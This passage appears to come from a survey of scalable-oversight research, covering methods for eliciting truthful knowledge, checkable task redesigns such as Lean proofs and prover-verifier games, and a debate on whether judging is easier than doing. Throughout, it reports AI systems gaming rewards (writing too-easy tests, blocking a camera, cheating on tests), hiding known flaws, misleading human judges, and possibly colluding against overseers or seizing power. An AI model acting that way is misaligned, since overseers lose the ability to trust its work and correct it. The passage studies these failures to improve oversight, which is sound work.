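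In the third task, the existing labels came from individual people, and ICM did better than those labels. The fourth task is the most relevant to oversight, because people were right only about 60% of the time, while the correct answers came from the authors' own records. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, another reward model did the scoring, so any mistakes that model missed would not show up in the results.

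ICM finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. This failure is harmless because no model could have guessed that preference. It would be worse if the model had a concept of truth but ICM found another concept that fitted the examples more easily. For example, it could find Alice's opinions, because they also predict one another.

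Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used CCS, probes trained on easy labelled statements, and, in place of ICM, a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When they added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

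Real data can cause other problems. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on examples of which at least 99% were safe, as would be the case in ordinary use, then had them pick out malicious computer commands. Only a probe trained on unrelated easy statements exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a small one. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as about mathematics. Combining methods helped in some cases but solved none of these problems reliably.

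### Disagreement between models

A second model may also reveal an error, even if it isn't more capable than the first. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising one model's answer is to another. The surprise score is 2 if the second model gives every word of the answer a probability of 50%, and 100 if it gives every word 1%. A high score suggests a mistake, even if the first model was confident in its answer.

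On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Pairs of similarly sized models from different developers did as well as pairs in which the second model was much more accurate, though models of similar size can still differ in ability. In one of the best pairs, both models had seven billion parameters, but one answered 56% of the questions correctly and the other 72%.

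The method did less well on other tests. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, a more accurate second model helped considerably. For one pair whose accuracy differed by one percentage point, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. On school mathematics, the method's AUROC was 0.62, only slightly better than the 0.58 from the first model's own uncertainty. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing the answers worked far better there, with an AUROC of about 0.90, though it takes more compute. Repeating the work was therefore a better check than reading the answer, at least for small models that had no chance to reason about what they read.

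Gorbett and Jana did not test a second model weaker than the first, which is the case that matters most for oversight. Two models that share a mistake also won't disagree about it, and the previous section described evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

### Training a model to admit faults

Developers could also reward a model for admitting faults in its own work. Models sometimes detect a flaw and leave it out of their answers, as the section on critiques described, so this reward could lead them to report more of the flaws they detect. An admission can also be easier to check than the work itself, because the overseer knows where to look.

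It is hard to decide which admissions of fault to reward. Suppose the overseer can detect 30% of the faults in a model's work. A model that admits every fault and a model that admits only the ones she could detect will look equally honest to her on that 30%. If admitting a fault also lowers the reward for the work, the second model gets more reward. Developers can remove this penalty by rewarding the work and the admission separately, but then both models get the same reward, and training doesn't favor the honest one. If the overseer treats faults she can't confirm as false alarms, the honest model is again at a disadvantage. The second model is a kind of human simulator, since it reports what the overseer would find.

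### Evidence where nobody knows the answer

Probes and consistent labels can work even when the overseer is no better at judging than at doing. But the model must represent the answer in a form the method can find, and something must separate that answer from everything else the model represents, including what people believe. A larger capability gap may make the answer easier to find. On common misconceptions, ICM fell somewhat short of training on correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but nearly matched it with a 70-billion-parameter one. However, more capable models are probably also better at simulating people, which makes the truth harder to separate from human belief.

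High accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence of success, because informed people are usually right about the answers too. Better tests use cases where informed people would be wrong but the researchers know the truth from another source. For example, the vault's developers could stage a theft that deceives the people who label the videos, then see whether the reporter reveals it. If it did, that would show it isn't merely simulating those people, but it could still be simulating someone better informed, such as the developers who staged the theft.

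Researchers also need to vary the other features that a method might find instead of truth, as Jayabahu did with allies and rivals and Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice, but they can only vary the features they think of. If a method finds one they missed, its answers will still be confident and consistent, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could stay hidden until it does serious damage. Canavan and colleagues also did not test models that deliberately interfere with the method.

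## Redesigning tasks so that their results can be checked

The methods described so far try to improve the judging while leaving the task as it is. Developers can also change the task. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a very hard sudoku has a solution. If the system only answers "yes", she has to solve the puzzle to check the answer. If she also asks for the completed grid, she can check it in a few minutes, so judging becomes much easier than doing. The change doesn't help if the system answers "no", because no single grid can show that a solution doesn't exist.

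Researchers have tried similar changes on much harder tasks. In each case, the overseer can easily check one part of the result but has to judge the rest another way or trust it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Even experts have found proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem hard to judge. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and several mathematicians examined it intensively for two months before they found a critical gap. Wiles needed about another year to repair it.

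Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do this checking. The author writes the proof in Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the ones before it. Proofs are much harder to write this way, because human authors skip obvious steps and rely on published results, while Lean requires everything to be spelled out. The redesign therefore widens the gap between judging and doing by making judging easier and doing harder.

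In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher occasionally told them what to work on next. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains no unproved placeholders, which Lean allows in unfinished work.

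Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was already leading a five-year project to formalise the theorem. He reports in *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, that he ran the checks on Anthropic's proof himself and that it passed. He didn't have to read 13 million lines to check it. The checks took nearly 20 times as long as checking Lean's whole mathematics library, even on a machine with 96 processor cores.

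Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that this is the intended statement. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives an example in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*. His project needed an inequality containing n^(3/2), and an AI coding tool translated it into Lean. The translation used whole-number division, which drops the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, quickly proved the wrong inequality, and Lean accepted the proof. Tao had looked over the translation and thought it was right. He writes that a human author might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy to prove.

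Tao expects that someone would have noticed the mistake when they tried to use the inequality later in the project. But no later step uses the final theorem, so people have to check its statement directly. Software can compare it with a separately written target statement, though Jason Rute (2025) points out in a discussion among Lean users that the target may be wrong too.

For Fermat's Last Theorem this risk is small. The statement is one line about whole numbers, and a comparison program confirmed that it matches the version in Lean's mathematics library. The proof defines many advanced objects, but nobody has to check those definitions to trust the result, because the theorem doesn't mention them. A wrong definition might have made the proof impossible to complete, but it couldn't have made a false theorem pass. Only people who want to build on the definitions need to check them.

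The checking program can have flaws as well. The Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July describe a flaw that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved, even a false one. The developers fixed it and recommend using a second, independently written checker.

A checked proof may also do little to help someone understand the theorem. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was sound, and thinks the Lean version adds essentially nothing to the mathematics. His own project also promised a document that lets people explore a more modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one. He is more excited about new research, where the same methods could reveal which papers rely on results that are "known to the experts" but nobody has written down.

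Most subjects don't have formal statements to check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* notes that nobody knows how to formalise a claim such as "this drug target is promising".

### Solutions written for a weaker reader

When no computer can check a piece of work, developers can still train a system to write it so that a less capable judge can follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI call this property *legibility* and study it with school mathematics problems.

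A model was first trained only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. In each round, a small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then wrote solutions in two roles. Training encouraged the "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover to write convincing but incorrect ones. The next round's verifier also learned from these solutions, so its training data included many of the tricks that had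 fooled earlier verifiers.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions, even though the training used no human judgments. By the end, its solutions were correct much more often than the original model's and just as easy to judge.

The model trained to give legible answers was still correct less often than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this drop in accuracy the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only for right answers.

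The method worked with verifiers whose initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. It failed with a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, and also with one as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier was too weak to check the work, and that the largest was so similar to the prover that the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. They can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

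In the RLHF experiment described earlier, models that had to explain their answers earned rewards for convincing explanations, whether or not the answers were right, and learned to mislead people. Kirchner and colleagues instead used the correct answers to train both the prover and the verifier, which may explain why their results differ. An overseer wouldn't have the correct answers to problems beyond her ability, so she would have to train the models on easier problems and hope that their solutions stay legible on harder ones.

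The training also produces a system that is good at deception. In a pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues warn was flawed, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on. A legible solution also lets a reader check the model's answer, but it may not reflect how the model found that answer.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites its solution so that a weaker model can check it, keeping the same answer. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own. A single model trained with a method like Kirchner's reached only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee think it might have done better if it could have reasoned before writing its solution. The experiment shows that rewriting a solution doesn't have to lower accuracy,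 but it did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### Conclusions that survive a few mistakes

Some conclusions rest on a great many small judgments, and remain true even if a few of them are wrong. An overseer can check a conclusion like this by sampling. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 customer complaints and reports that more than half are about late deliveries, when the true figure is 45%. To reach its false conclusion, it must have misclassified more than 500 complaints, or 5%. A person who checks one complaint at random has at most a 95% chance of missing the problem. If she checks 60, the chance that she misses it every time is at most

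0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

so she catches at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time. She would need no more checks for 10 million complaints than for 10,000. If as few as 1% of wrong answers could change the conclusion, she would need about 300.

Chen and colleagues call a computation *robust* if changing a small share of the judgments it relies on can't change its result. They design proofs that let one untrusted AI system convince a much weaker verifier of a robust computation's result. Debate is the main alternative, but it needs a second system that argues for the truth.

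Spot checks alone are not enough when later questions depend on earlier answers. The system might ask the wrong follow-up questions, combine the answers incorrectly, or change answers after seeing which ones the verifier wants to check. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the system commit to its answers at the start, using a kind of numerical fingerprint, and then prove that it carried out each stage correctly. This takes the verifier a lot of work, but much less than repeating the whole computation. They also describe a method that needs just one lookup, but it works only if the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no reason to expect human judgments to fit it.

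*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method, in which an overseer who controls the computer saves a copy of the AI system's state and returns to it later. She lets the system work out all its answers and saves its state. Then she asks about one answer, restores the saved state, and asks about another. Because the system has no memory of her earlier questions, it can't adjust its responses to fit them. The method fails if the system can store notes somewhere that she doesn't reset.

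Guan and colleagues tested the method with the judge from the first debate experiment, a small program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels. For computations that used this judge up to 67 million times, the verifier typically had to consult it only about 76 times. The verifier also has to check how the system combined the judge's answers, so the method saved computing time only for computations with more than about seven million judgments. If a person made each judgment, the method would save a great deal of effort on much smaller computations.

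These methods can't work for every computation. As Chen and colleagues explain, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that a single untrusted system can't always convince a verifier who makes only a few checks. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all.

Many important conclusions depend on a single detail. Chen and colleagues use a long legal contract as an example of work that is expensive to check. One harmful clause can ruin a contract, and a lawyer who reads 60 of its 500 clauses at random will miss that clause 88% of the time. Whether a company broke the law may likewise depend on one email. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This makes a conclusion less sensitive to random errors, but it does not help if everyone makes the same mistake about the crucial clause.

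*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another way around the impossibility result. Whoever supplies a judgment can sign it with a cryptographic key, as a laboratory might sign its test results for a new drug. The verifier can then confirm that the AI system has reported the results accurately, without repeating any tests. This works for conclusions that aren't robust, but the laboratory still has to run every test, and the verifier has to trust the laboratory.

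These proofs show only that the conclusion follows from the judgments people would give. If people are systematically wrong about enough of the questions, the system will pass every spot check even though its conclusion is false.

### Approving steps instead of outcomes

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an action for everything that follows from it. A system can therefore learn a plan whose early steps look innocent but later help it deceive the judge. By the time the judge sees the outcome, she may be unable to tell how the system achieved it.

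In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind change what the overseer judges. As the system proposes each step, she says how useful she expects it to be. Training then rewards the step for its immediate result and her approval, and nothing that happens later affects that reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because only the overseer's approval takes the future into account.

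In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it if the program passed, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. The new method didn't reward the model's tests for the program's later success, so the model had no reason to prefer easy ones. In another experiment, a simulated agent moved boxes in view of a camera, and ordinary training taught it to block the camera first so that it could collect more reward. Training on approval prevented this too. The overseer didn't have to recognise either trick, as long as she didn't rate the step that set it up above the honest alternatives.

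The method doesn't prevent a single step from misleading the overseer, such as a program with a well-hidden flaw. It also limits the system to plans whose value she can foresee. An amateur chess player who has to approve each move might reject a sacrifice that wins the game 15 moves later. The system would then never learn to play it, because the win comes too late to count towards the reward for that move. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this can reduce performance. The system can still do better than the overseer could alone if she recognises good steps she wouldn't have thought of. If she is no better at recognising good steps than at finding them, it will plan about as well as she does.

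### Scores in place of vague goals

Developers can also replace a goal such as "write a good report" with something they can measure. They often do this with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a person or a model judges separately. The criteria for a medical research report might be that it gives the number of patients, mentions side effects and cites a source for each claim. Each criterion is easier to judge than the whole report, and the results add up to a score that developers can use for training.

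But the score doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. A report could meet every criterion and still draw the wrong conclusion from its evidence. Training makes such omissions worse, because the system gains nothing from qualities that aren't scored. Some criteria are also vague. To decide whether "the argument is convincing", the grader has to make much the same judgment as she would without a rubric, and a system can learn to exploit her mistakes.

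*Proof-Carrying Cognition* compares a real measurement with a learned substitute in a small experiment. The task was to find a short program that turned given inputs into the right outputs. Programs chosen from 2,048 candidates by running them got 83% of the outputs right. Programs chosen by a scoring model, which had learned to predict success from a program's surface features, got 10% right, barely more than the 8% for a program picked at random. The scoring model did better with fewer candidates to choose from. In a larger version of the experiment, its choices stopped improving but did not get worse.

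Anthropic asked its automated alignment researchers, the Claude agents described in the section on weak labels, to raise a single number, the performance gap recovered. An experiment could produce this number for any proposal, so the agents could try many ideas without waiting for a person to read them. If Anthropic had simply asked for better ways of supervising strong models, people would have had to judge each proposal.

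But the score didn't measure whether the methods would work on other tasks, and their strong results carried over only partly. Calculating the score also required knowing the correct answers, so this kind of redesign suits research on problems whose answers people can already check. A later section covers research with no agreed score.

### What the checkable version may omit

An objection to all these redesigns is that the parts of a task that are easiest to check may not be the parts that matter, and a system trained on the checkable version will get better only at that version. The objection held for the automated researchers, whose scores were weak evidence of how useful their methods would be in practice.

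The best reply is that people can judge separately whether the new task captures what they wanted, which may be much easier than judging the work. To trust the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader has to understand one line instead of 13 million. Tao's wrong inequality is consistent with this reply, because the mistake was in a short statement that people could inspect and correct. The reply also works for the customer complaints, because anyone can see that a claim about most of the complaints doesn't depend on a handful of them.

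The reply is much weaker for rubrics. Knowing whether a list of criteria captures what makes research good takes much of the judgment that the rubric was supposed to replace. The rubric's writer can at least look for bad work that scores well, or test the result in a setting that didn't contribute to the score. Anthropic did the second when it tried the agents' methods on other tasks, and the weaknesses soon became clear.

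Developers can also keep measuring what they want directly, even if only occasionally. In another small experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a model trained against a fixed scoring model until the true quality of its programs had fallen by 90%. When the researchers ran a tenth of the programs and used the results to update the scoring model, the final quality was six times as high. This method requires some way to find out the truth, such as running the program or waiting for the outcome of a clinical trial.

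A redesign may also stop helping as the work becomes more ambitious. Lean can check a proof however capable its author is, but only if people can state what the proof should show. That statement is short for a program that sorts a list, but for a program that runs a hospital safely, it would have to cover every way a patient could come to harm. Checking the statement could then be as hard as checking the program.

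## The dispute over whether judging is easier in general

Most of these redesigns need someone who can state what the result should be. Researchers disagree about how often people can do this, and about how often people can recognise good work they could not have produced. The disagreement matters most for a plan in which AI systems do *alignment research* (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) and people check the results. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, the plan could lead them to trust a dangerous system.

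Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who helped develop many of the methods described so far, think that judging is easier than doing in most fields, including this one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think relying on this is a mistake.

### The case that judging is easier

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls the claim that judging is easier than doing a very general principle and gives it as one of five reasons for his optimism. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, adds everyday examples. Professional sport exists because spectators can tell who plays well without being able to play well themselves. A shopper can work out which smartphone she prefers, though she couldn't build one. Leike accepts exceptions such as encryption, which is much easier to do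 than to break, and asks whether the work people want from AI systems is another.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, says that in virtually every field of research and development, judging work is "much, much easier" than doing it. For example, confirming that general relativity explains the observations is far easier than inventing the theory, and testing a quantum computer is easier than building one. He has less objective evidence for subjects like philosophy, but thinks judging is easier there too.

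These examples show that judging is usually easier when authors want their work to succeed and others have years to test it. Even then, judges make mistakes. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

Leike also argues that human alignment research depends on the same advantage. If recognising a good idea were as hard as having it, nobody could convince colleagues of one, and the field would have to wait for everyone to think of it independently. This is a good reason to expect some advantage, but it doesn't show that people reject bad ideas, which can also spread.

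### Programs that halt

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, thinks the intuition that judging is easier than doing comes from problems like sudoku. These problems belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Because NP includes only problems that are easy to check, Wentworth finds it unimpressive that judging is easier than doing within it. One commenter replies that this undersells the idea, because the definition of NP doesn't require any of its problems to be hard to solve. The claim that some of them are hard is the unproved P versus NP conjecture.

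Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a computer program *halts*, meaning it eventually stops running. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one line that prints "hello" will do. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

To see why, suppose a checker were always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

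The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the generator can choose one easy program while the judge has to handle all of them. The judge would have no trouble with the program that prints "hello". Another commenter suggests a closer comparison, in which a single piece of work is easy to produce and hard to judge. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but confirming that a given number is the product of two primes may require factoring it, which can be extremely hard. The difficulty disappears if the judge can ask for the two primes, so the gap depends partly on what evidence the generator has to provide.

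### Rejecting whatever is unclear

Christiano replies that a judge doesn't have to decide every case. Suppose she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If she gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, she would need very precise instruments to check it, but she can ask for a taller one. Similarly, if she asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the standard rules of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one, she can send it back and ask for a program that obviously halts.

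Accepting only clear cases does little harm when clear examples are easy to produce, as they are for sand and for halting programs. It does more harm when good work is also unclear. Suppose that 10% of research proposals are good, that 1% of the bad ones look clear and convincing to the judge, and that she accepts only proposals that look this way. The table shows how her results change with the share of good proposals that meet this standard.

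| Good proposals that look clear | Proposals needed for each good one accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 15% |
| 10% | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 90% |

In a 2022 discussion of his post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike says that rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, because developers can use more computing power to generate more proposals. This solves the problem in the second column but not the one in the third, because the number of misleading proposals also grows and their share of what she accepts stays the same.

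Training can change these numbers. The experiments on legibility suggest that a system can learn to write more clearly, which would raise the share of good work that passes. But training a system to satisfy the judge can also make misleading work more common. If no version of a good idea would be clear to her, asking the system to try again won't help.

### Work designed to pass

Wentworth objects that the judge may face an adversary who looks for work that will fool her. Programmers can stick to methods they understand in their own code, but when they judge other people's code, they have to deal with whatever they receive. Secure software also has to withstand every attack, so one overlooked weakness makes it unsafe. He says reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expects that if missing a problem carried the death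 penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

Christiano answers that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thinks delegating work to AI systems requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not near certainty. As with the safety case for debate, this standard is reasonable only where no single mistake could be catastrophic.

Christiano agrees that it is much harder to show that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because the defender has to search everywhere for a weakness that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But AI systems can point out weaknesses, and a weakness is usually easy to confirm once it has been pointed out. Christiano looked at some winning entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had shown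 them where it was. He asked for examples of weaknesses that remain hard to confirm even then.

Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He also cites the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a correct objection to a false argument. Another commenter points out that juries may fail for other reasons, such as not understanding the legal standard or choosing to ignore it.

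Christiano suggests looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where someone can eventually settle the matter. For example, if a judge can't follow an explanation of a security flaw, the person who found it can demonstrate it by carrying out the attack. This works well for software, but it is less useful for arguments about how a future AI system will behave, because there may be no safe way to demonstrate the flaw. Confirming some flaws also doesn't show that no others remain, as the section on critiques explained.

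In the discussion of Leike's post, Wentworth argues that only a small fraction of all possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals are good. One commenter illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that 2^100 possible documents contain correct proposals, 2^200 look right to an expert after a month of study, and 2^150 still look right after five years. Even then, only one in 2^50 of the convincing documents, or about one in 10^15, would be correct.

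Christiano points out that the same count applies to documents written by people, who don't pick convincing documents at random, so it matters which ones an author or a training process is likely to find. Wentworth replies that people can examine the thinking behind their own proposals, whereas an AI system's thinking may be very different from the explanation it gives. Christiano expects fooling a judge to be easier than doing good work when the judge has little time, but expects good work to soon become easier if the judge has more time and help from well-informed critics. The experiment in which RLHF taught models to mislead people fits the first half of this prediction, since the judges had only three to ten minutes, but it did not test the second half.

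Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that people can't tell which ideas about alignment are good and so have no sound way to choose among an AI system's proposals. Christiano describes him as confident that any system capable enough to help with alignment would also be trying to kill people. Such a system would have a strong reason to hide flaws in its work. Yudkowsky also seems to expect that these systems would be so good at manipulation that having them debate one another would be pointless, and that they would cooperate against the people checking them.

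Christiano thinks AI systems will be useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. He sees no strong reason to expect superhuman persuasion before superhuman research, especially if developers train the systems mainly to do research. He agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems could take control permanently, and that developers won't get a second chance if the first system able to do so is misaligned. They therefore disagree largely about what abilities and goals AI systems will have by the time people need their help.

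### "Easier" and "easy"

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that people delegate badly even without an adversary. He says that if he researched any of the products in his house in depth, such as the keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have no incentive to fix these faults because buyers don't notice them. For example, a badly positioned desk and screen may cause a sore neck hours later, and the sufferer may never connect the two.

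Wentworth suspects that Christiano believes judging is generally easy, not just easier than doing. Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano on the diamond-vault problem, disputes this account. He says, for example, that Christiano considers it hard to judge whether someone is good at their job.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replies that a refrigerator's hidden faults are irrelevant unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. He is right about which activity is easier, since a buyer who would struggle to build a refrigerator can confirm that one keeps food cold. But Wentworth's examples show that even when judging is much easier than doing, a judge can still accept seriously flawed work.

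Shah also gives a reason to delegate that depends less on how well people judge. Suppose that developers have AI systems twice as capable as people and need to align systems four times as capable. The existing systems' help improves the odds if they are aligned, and if they are misaligned, more research by people alone is unlikely to help much. This argument takes the pace of AI progress as given. Developers who could stop would want to know whether their existing systems were aligned, and finding out requires judging them. Shah accepts that the difficulty of judging affects whether people should work on slowing AI progress.

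### Properties nobody thought to check

The refrigerator example also shows a problem that more computing power won't solve. To choose the best refrigerator by her long-term values, a buyer would need a test for "best", and she can't write one. Wentworth adds that an AI could give her a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best, but she still couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about her values were correct.

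Sometimes people know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. In another of Wentworth's examples, a hundred people each make one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is faulty. After it fails, the person who made a connector still doesn't know whether hers worked. Finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself.

Mark Xu accuses Wentworth of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to check to the much stronger claim that most of the important ones are. Wentworth replies that one such property can block the plan if people's survival depends on it. His candidates are whether a system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI system, and whether it understands words like "human" and "dead" as people do in unfamiliar situations.

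Xu answers that strategic deception covers many kinds of behaviour, and people can detect some of them. If they find that a training method often produces deceptive systems, they can stop using it until they understand it better. The detectable cases are useful evidence about deception in general, but only if they resemble the undetectable ones. Xu thinks that, with current understanding, just selecting systems that don't appear deceptive is fairly unlikely to work.

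### Whether alignment research can recognise good work

Christiano places alignment research somewhere between mathematics, where people can recognise a proof they could never have found, and fields where everything depends on complicated judgments. Wentworth thinks that whether judging is easier depends on whether a field has precise concepts. Mathematics and physics have them, but he thinks alignment research does not yet. Christiano responds that people can also recognise a good new concept much more easily than they can invent it.

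In the same discussion, Wei Dai worries that people accept alignment proposals too readily. He says the history of philosophy is full of convincing arguments with hidden flaws. He also guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of the effort that researchers had spent learning to recognise good encryption, including discovering the attacks it has to resist. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. Christiano still thinks it is clearly easier to recognise a good encryption system than to design one. Both could be right, because judging a new design may be easy only after a field has done the much harder work of learning what to look for.

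Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He is most optimistic about work that they can check through experiments, formal methods or both. An experiment might test whether a training method reduces deception, and a formal method might prove that a program has a certain property. He calls the rest *conceptual* alignment research, which might include an argument about whether a system that passes every test would still behave well if it had the chance to seize power.

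Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable work first and using the results to help automate conceptual research safely. In reply to comments, he says that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people can test a surprising claim without having thought of it themselves. He acknowledges that they still have to interpret the results and judge which measurements better capture what they care about. The plan therefore requires some conceptual judgment from the start, and it works only if experiments make that judgment more reliable.

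Leike's recent view of the field is more qualified than his general principle suggests. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he says the problem increasingly looks solvable, but recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on the tests used to judge its code. In a post on X about Anthropic's automated researchers, Leike (2026) writes that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. Anthropic therefore started with the scored problem described earlier, hoping that progress on it would let the agents do research that people can only supervise weakly. This plan is close to Carlsmith's proposal and consistent with Leike's principle, since recognising good research may take less taste than producing it.

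Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic about this fuzzier research because they think human judgment of it is systematically flawed. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports his impression that AI systems barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. If he is right, AI systems may do worst on the work that most needs careful judging.

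### Which designs each view supports

Leike says RLHF might be enough to train the first systems that do useful alignment research if people could reliably reject bad alignment proposals without help, but he thinks they probably can't. He relies on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at producing them. This claim supports using critiques, recursive reward modelling and debate, as long as people can confirm a flaw once an AI system has pointed it out.

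Leike numbers the levels of recursive reward modelling, starting with tasks that people can judge alone. At level two, people judge with help from an assistant trained on level one. He thinks this level would already achieve a lot, since it would include any alignment research whose flaws people could confirm once told about them. But it is hard to tell which level a task belongs to, and an AI system may identify the level better than its trainers can and exploit that advantage.

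Wentworth's view counts against any design that trains a system only on whether people approve of the result, because people may miss what matters most. He is especially critical of an idealised form of iterated amplification in which each assistant delegates parts of its task to further assistants. He expects each step to repeat the same problems of delegation, and says his main response is to "run away screaming". His view favours research into precise concepts first, which could later give people something definite to check. He still thinks outsourcing most alignment work has a significant chance of success, though he doesn't expect it to usually work.

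As one commenter suggests, training AI systems to imitate existing alignment research avoids part of his objection because it doesn't reward a system for impressing a reviewer. However, it may keep the system close to the research people already do.

Yudkowsky's view rules out the most oversight methods. If every system capable of helping is already hostile, people can't trust its critiques, subtask answers or debate arguments. Christiano replies that these methods don't need the systems to be well-intentioned. He argues that developers can keep training until they find a system that raises compelling objections to another system's proposals. People would still need to recognise which objections are sound.

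Christiano says that his main hopes for alignment don't depend on judging being easier, and that his research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong. Eliciting what a system knows, as in the diamond-vault problem, is meant to address the kind of hidden property that worries Wentworth.

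## Frontier work where judging may be as hard as doing

Carlsmith and Leike would both begin with alignment research that people can check, so their plans depend on how much research is of that kind. The same question arises for other work at the limit of what AI systems can do, such as mathematics, software and strategy. Cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest five reasons why such work can be hard to judge:

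- There is more of it than people can read.
- Experts don't agree on what makes it good.
- Its outcome arrives late or only once.
- It claims that something doesn't exist.
- It comes from a long run by an AI agent, whose conduct matters as well as its result.

### More results than people can read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, produced largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Reading the results takes far longer. One manuscript is 199 pages long, and the list of abstracts alone is about 40 pages.

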